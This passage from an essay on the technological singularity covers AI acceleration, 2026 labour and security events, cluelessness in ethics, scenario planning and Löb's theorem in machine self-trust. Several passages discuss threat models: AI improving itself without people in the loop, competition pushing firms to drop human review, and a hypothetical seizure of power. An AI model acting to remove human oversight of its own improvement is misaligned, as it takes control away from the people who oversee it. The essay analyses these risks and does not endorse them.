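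Their position has since become more conditional. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but still expect people and organizations to set the pace more than AI's abilities do. They don't treat the bottlenecks as fixed. If clinical trials are delaying new drugs, for instance, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster. Each speedup of this kind would reduce f in the formula above and leave people less time to understand what was coming.

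A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more basic objection in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. When machines replaced muscles, people moved on to work that needed brains, and the critic asks what they will move on to when machines replace brains too. This weakens the friction argument because most of the friction in David's story came from people having to redesign factories and learn new jobs. If AI systems also did that work, it would probably go much faster.

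### A horizon that moves

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity". A horizon depends on where the observer stands, and it recedes as they approach. He thought most people had already passed the point where they could follow the development of civilization, and that the future would look about equally confusing to them whatever happened.

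Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes the same experience more cheerfully. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote. He thinks progress is one smooth curve, although it looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back. Altman's company sells AI, so he has an interest in making the change seem gentle. He is right that people quickly get used to new things, but this is weak evidence that they understand them, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots without knowing how they work.

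A moving horizon can also get closer, because forecasts go out of date sooner when discoveries come faster. If progress speeds up tenfold, each year will still seem fairly normal when it comes, but people may no longer be able to forecast as far ahead as it takes to pass a law or train a doctor.

### A century in ten years

William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think that sort of acceleration is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. To illustrate, they imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists would have split uranium in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about eight months later. Astronauts would have landed on the Moon in 1929.

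On the same scale, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to about 31 hours, but people would still have needed as much time to read, argue and sleep. One of Khrushchev's messages took 12 hours to reach Washington, which would have been more than a third of the crisis. The danger here is that the people in charge would have to decide before they understood the events, even if a historian with a few years to study them could explain them in human concepts.

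In the 1998 email discussion, Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past each other, and noted that such strain often ends in a sudden break. Hanson replied that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that economies have long grown this way.

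Hanson is right that the lag isn't new, but the same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the leaders' technology doubles in power every D years and another group is L years behind, the leaders' technology is 2^(L/D) times as powerful. With a three-year lag and a three-year doubling time, it is twice as powerful. If the doubling time falls to six months and the lag stays the same, it is 64 times as powerful. Someone in the slower group may then be unable to understand what the faster group is doing, even though both groups consist of ordinary people.

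AI progress might not get that fast. Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow it on the way to superintelligence, and what could offset each one.

| What could slow AI down | What could offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, greater efficiency and new infrastructure |
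| Present neural networks are not enough | New designs, perhaps with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers who need fewer experiments |
| AI can't form its own concepts | Large groups of AI systems, or learning from direct experience |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work well enough to guide training | AI that helps to write and grade the tests |
| Governments or the public slow it down deliberately | Economic pressure and competition between countries |

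They don't know which column will prove stronger. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the fourth row alone is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept improving its chips at a steady rate, but each researcher's contribution fell by a factor of 18.

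Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could make up for this. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Training that many human researchers would take years and cost much more. But the artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that very fast growth will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population on that day was a little over 8 billion. This is a good objection to models in which intelligence becomes infinite, as it does after 18 months in one of Bostrom's. It is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because a century of progress in a decade only requires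 progress to be ten times as fast for ten years.

### What happened in 2026

AI has spread much faster than electric motors did, at least by number of users. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. But the number of users can overstate how much people use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but estimated that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

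In September 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, and guessed that the whole revolution could take a century. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), also thinks people are adopting AI in an entirely ordinary way. These are opinions, not measurements, but they fit what has happened in software, where AI has gone furthest. Narayanan observes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are.

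Research on young workers shows that even a slow change can be hard to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their paper's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France found that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

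Both sides can cite these results. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, there was no mass unemployment in any of the three countries, as the friction argument would predict. But even with good data and familiar concepts, economists still disagree about how much of the fall in youth hiring AI has caused. High interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain some of it. Slow change gives people more time to study AI's effects, but other things also change during that time, which makes those effects harder to isolate.

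Software can change much faster than employment. In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

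Everyone involved could make sense of these events. Engineers have understood security flaws and fixes for decades, and they coped within days, so a fast change can still be understandable. But slow adoption added to the danger, because website owners who took a month to install the fix gave attackers a month to break in. Slow adoption protects people from a new technology only if those who would use it against them also adopt it slowly.

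The next emergency might involve many more flaws at once. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand ways for an ordinary user to take control of a computer running Linux, and drafted fixes. If one engineer needed a day to review each fix, the job would take about four working years. The engineer could understand any one fix, but would meanwhile have to leave most of the flaws open or trust fixes that no person had read.

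### When friction stops protecting people

The friction argument assumes that people do the adopting. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible world of fully automated companies that trade with one another in markets of AI agents. Such a company could replace every worker with a better version by loading a new model, without having to retrain staff or persuade managers. Its AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so the company would need fewer of the management layers that slow down large organizations.

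AI companies are already the fastest adopters of their own products. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. American factories took more than twenty years to make a similar shift to electric power. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, however, and people still supervised the work. Narayanan also points out that handing tasks to AI does not automate the whole process. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to write down as instructions, and calls this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it keeps people in control. He thinks they could lose that control in a closed loop where AI improves AI without them, and he would regulate that loop directly.

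But a company that keeps the bottleneck is at a disadvantage against rivals that remove it. If two banks use the same AI system to approve loans, but only one has a person check every decision, the other can answer customers sooner and charge less. The careful bank may then stop checking to keep up, even if it would prefer that every bank checked. Competition between countries works similarly. Genewein and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, one of their co-authors, who argues that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those which resist tend to lose influence or disappear. Over time, this favors technologies that help states compete, whether or not they are good for people.

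Computerized trading has already removed much of the human delay from financial markets. On May 6, 2010, when computers were doing much of the trading, American share prices fell by about 5 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, all in about half an hour. Regulators published their explanation almost five months later, and economists still argue about how much each cause contributed. People could understand the crash in outline afterwards, but no one could have understood it in time to step in.

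In response, the exchanges now automatically pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too quickly, which gives people a few minutes to look at what is happening. Regulators could require this because every American exchange has to follow their rules. Rival governments racing to build more powerful AI have no shared regulator, and a country that paused alone would have to trust the others not to use the time to get ahead.

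## How can anyone plan for events they cannot foresee?

A government deciding whether to pause AI has to compare what would happen if it paused with what would happen if it didn't. If nobody could know anything about life after a singularity, the government couldn't make that comparison. This is why Bostrom objected in 1998 that complete unpredictability would make trying to steer the singularity pointless.

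This follows, but only from complete ignorance. A doctor may not know whether a patient will live but still know that a drug raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 percent. Planners need to know what difference an action makes, and they can often know this without being able to forecast the result. Vinge didn't treat planning as pointless either. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that if superhuman intelligence arrives gradually, speculating about what it might be like is "a matter of life and death".

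Some philosophers doubt that people know even the difference their actions make.

### The old lady and the dictator

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost none of the consequences of their actions. In one version of his example, a doctor saves the life of a pregnant woman whose descendants, many centuries later, include Hitler. Lenman meant this as an objection to judging actions by their results.

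Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that trivial actions have such effects too. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different person is born, and everything that person does is partly a result of your help.

The good and bad surprises won't cancel out exactly. Suppose your action has a million unforeseen effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. Their net effect, whether good or bad, will on average be about 800 times as large as a single effect. So the chance that helping the old lady makes the world better in the end is hardly more than 50 percent.

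Greaves thinks you should help her anyway. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If you give the two stories equal probabilities, they cancel out in the expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. That leaves only the benefit you can foresee, which favors helping.

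Lenman had objected that this relies on the "principle of indifference", the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when no evidence favors any of them. The rule can give contradictory probabilities for the same event, depending on how the possibilities are divided. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you can't see, the chance that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into ten colors. Greaves accepts that the rule has limits nobody has worked out, but thinks it plainly gives the right answer about the old lady.

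Greaves is more worried by what she calls "complex cluelessness". In these cases, people have some reasons to think that an action's unforeseen effects will be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is giving bed nets to families in malarial regions. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good or bad in the long run. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

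Pausing AI looks like a complex case. A pause would give researchers more time to work on safety, but it might bind only the careful developers while reckless ones caught up. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves's examples are mostly about consequences that people can at least describe. Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, or having only a vague idea of it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time. He concludes that they can't justifiably rank any strategy above any other. His summary of the argument, DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), has three premises:

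1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, you need reason to think that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would expect it to do more good.
2. If your grasp of the consequences is vague enough, you have no such reason.
3. For consequences across the whole future, everyone's grasp is that vague.

Yudkowsky's change of view shows how much one missing consideration can matter. At the 1998 symposium, he argued that the singularity would be good and was nearly inevitable. Vinge found this view attractive but noticed that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true. Yudkowsky now expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. If his current view is right, anyone who took his earlier advice and hurried the singularity along was working toward a catastrophe.

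One reply is that since we don't know whether the unknown consequences are good or bad, we should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that this reasoning fails as soon as someone discovers one of them. A tenant who finds a hidden charge in a contract will suspect more charges, not assume that the remaining surprises are as likely to be discounts. Another reply is that everyone has to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that being forced to choose between two actions doesn't give you a reason to think either is better.

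*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West shows that under this model they can estimate how much they are probably missing. The model fits some oversights well, but it fits less well when the missing fact is one that nobody has discovered, such as nuclear fission in 1900.

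West's essay was one of 76 in an August 2026 competition to refute DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won by arguing that people can rule out some actions even if they are clueless about the rest. Suppose you have no idea which of two possible worlds you are in. Action A does 10 units of good in the first world and none in the second, action B does the reverse, and action C does 4 units in both. Flipping a coin to choose between A and B gives an expected 5 units in either world, so you should prefer the coin flip to C.

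Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked this argument but thought it offered little guidance. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be the best choice by one reasonable estimate and a terrible one by another, and Thornley's method would not rule it out. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

I think the argument's scope matters more for Vinge's question than whether its premises are true. The argument concerns the total effect on everyone who will ever live, and DiGiovanni accepts that people can choose sensibly when treating a headache. They know roughly how headaches work and have often treated them successfully. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next twenty years has an almost equally limited aim, but nobody has experience of superintelligence.

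In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow those patterns without tracing every effect. This is good advice in ordinary life. But people learned which patterns work in a world without superhuman minds, and they can't be sure the same patterns will work once such minds exist. Planners therefore have reason to look for methods that need as little forecasting as possible.

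### Filling in the matrix

The oldest such method is to write several scenarios and ask what one would do in each. At the 1998 symposium, Mitchell Porter suggested making this systematic. He proposed collecting every scenario for the singularity, including those in which it never happens, and identifying the questions on which their assumptions differ, such as whether AI can improve itself without human help. Each question becomes one axis of a table, so that each cell is a possible set of answers and an empty cell is a scenario nobody has written yet.

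A table of scenarios built from three yes-or-no questions has 8 cells, but ten questions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Vinge said that planners often do best with three or four scenarios and a few wildcards. He still found the full table attractive for the singularity, and thought a novelist could set stories in almost every cell. He valued scenarios partly because planners can use them to identify signs to watch for.

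Governments and research groups now use scenarios to plan for AI. Britain's Government Office for Science drew up a set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and released *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes five futures that range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG doesn't present its scenarios as predictions, unlike *AI 2027*, whose forecasters graded their story against events. Officials are meant to test a policy against all five futures to see where it fails.

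Scenario writers need to know which questions matter, even if they don't know which future will come. Someone filling in Porter's table in 1900 could have noticed an empty cell, but not that the table lacked an axis for nuclear weapons. Scenario writers also have to be able to describe life in each cell. If Vinge's third claim is true, and people couldn't understand a superhuman world even after it arrived, their descriptions in the most important cells would not match that world.

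### Choosing a policy by its regrets

Writing scenarios doesn't settle which policy to choose. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, is meant to help with that choice. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which present actions would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

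Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. The table below gives each policy an invented score from 0 to 100 in each of three futures, with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI stalls | AI improves steadily | AI improves itself very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 60 (0) | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 70 |
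| Stop building | 50 (10) | 20 (80) | 70 (0) | 80 |
| Build in stages, with the power to halt | 55 (5) | 80 (20) | 50 (20) | 20 |

Building in stages never has a regret above 20, though it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures. If planners decide in advance that they can accept a regret of up to 25, it is the only policy that stays within that limit in all three. They can choose it without agreeing on how likely each future is.

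Someone who was sure that AI wouldn't stall, and who gave the very fast future less than a 2-in-7 chance, would expect a higher score from building as fast as possible than from the safer plan. Robust decision making is meant for people who don't trust their probabilities enough to act on them in this way.

Real studies use computers to examine far more futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a 2000 study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology offered large economies of scale or people learned about it by adopting it. From this, policymakers could see what to find out next. In the last step of such a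 study, analysts search the remaining possibilities for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and try to improve the policy.

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. In the table, building as fast as possible has an acceptable regret in two futures out of three. If the analysts divided steady improvement into five versions with the same scores, its regret would be acceptable in six out of seven, and it would look much safer even though the world had not changed. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, as the principle of indifference does. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this worry may be answerable. They also point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

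Unawareness is a bigger problem for the method. Suppose the planners had overlooked a fourth future, in which whoever holds the power to halt AI uses it to take over the country. Say building as fast as possible scores 80 there and the other two policies score 0. Once this future is included, building in stages has a largest regret of 80, while building as fast as possible has a largest regret of 70, the lowest of the three. Lempert and his colleagues know that such omissions happen and encourage users to keep adding futures and strategies. But the method still assumes that planners know the main possibilities and can say how good each would be.

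### Approving a machine without predicting it

Planners can also judge the machine itself. Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. Knowing how it searched through possible moves gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs you can't predict. By Vinge's principle, anyone who builds a machine smarter than themselves will have to reason this way.

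A machine that builds a better successor would face the same problem. Suppose the first machine acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and the successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The first machine can't list the successor's future actions, so it has to reason about all of them together. It can infer that the successor will have proved that each action serves the goal. But to conclude that each action does serve the goal, it must assume that whatever those axioms prove is true.

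In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that stands in the way. If a system of axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can already prove P. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
2. Construct a statement S that says, "If S has a proof, then P is true." Logicians have a standard way of making statements that refer to themselves.
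3. If S has a proof, the system can prove what S says. It can also check that proof, and so prove that S has one. Putting these together gives a proof of P.
4. The system can itself prove the result of step 3, that if S has a proof, then so does P. Together with step 1, this gives "if S has a proof, then P is true". That is S, so S now has a proof.
5. By step 3, P has a proof too.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that 0 equals 1, which would make it useless. The first machine can therefore trust its successor's proofs only for statements it can already prove, so it would have to check the successor's actions one by one. It could safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own, and each generation could prove less than the last.

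Researchers have found partial ways around this. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates, though it would need far too much computing power to be practical. Löb's theorem also leaves room for trust based on evidence. It means that a machine that acts on proofs can't guarantee from its own axioms that a successor reasoning in the same way will always be right. But Deep Blue's programmers had good evidence that it would play well without having a proof, and today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

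People can judge a design this way only if they know the machine's goal and how it pursues it. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but nobody writes a language model's goals that way. The experiment with insecure code shows how badly researchers can misjudge what a model has learned.

### Vinge's symptoms

People might notice a singularity coming even if they can't foresee it in detail. In his 1998 replies, Vinge named several symptoms to watch for.

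One of them concerned software. He imagined a world in 2050 where AI had failed because large programs kept breaking down as they grew more complex. He invented a half-serious law for this world, that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so going from a million operations a second to a trillion would make software just twice as useful. He would bet on this outcome if programmers kept specifying everything exactly, but on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. He thought the most powerful systems might fit that second description in ten or fifteen years.

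He was right about the date. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples and is loosely modeled on the brain, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks. But a sign is weaker evidence of a coming singularity if it was likely to appear anyway. Suppose this one had a 90 percent chance of appearing if a singularity was coming and a 60 percent chance if AI was going to level off at about human ability. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of a singularity only from 50 to 60 percent.

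Vinge's second, more direct symptom of a developing singularity was that the most effective research organizations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, which suggests that this is beginning to happen.

The estimate doesn't show that the shortage has ended. Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, and people would still be the bottleneck. Human researchers' salaries would be a good independent check, since they should fall if the shortage ends.

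The third symptom is "true, persistent technological unemployment", by which Vinge meant that jobs disappear and don't reappear in other sectors. The employment studies of 2026 don't show this, but they could hardly have done so yet, because it takes years to establish that job losses are permanent. Research automation is therefore the better early warning. Lasting unemployment might become clear only after the most important decisions have been made.

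Even the better sign can change quickly. Anthropic's estimate for February was less than 1 percent, so a regulator who checked only each February would not have noticed the rise until a year later. Planners can save time by deciding in advance what they will do when a measure passes a certain level. This still requires the sign to come early enough for them to act, which it would not if the change took hours, as Vinge thought it might.

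Watching can also make things worse. Vinge described "a grim little story" in which two countries race to build a superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and each sign of progress on one side makes the other hurry, until both take very big chances in the final hours.
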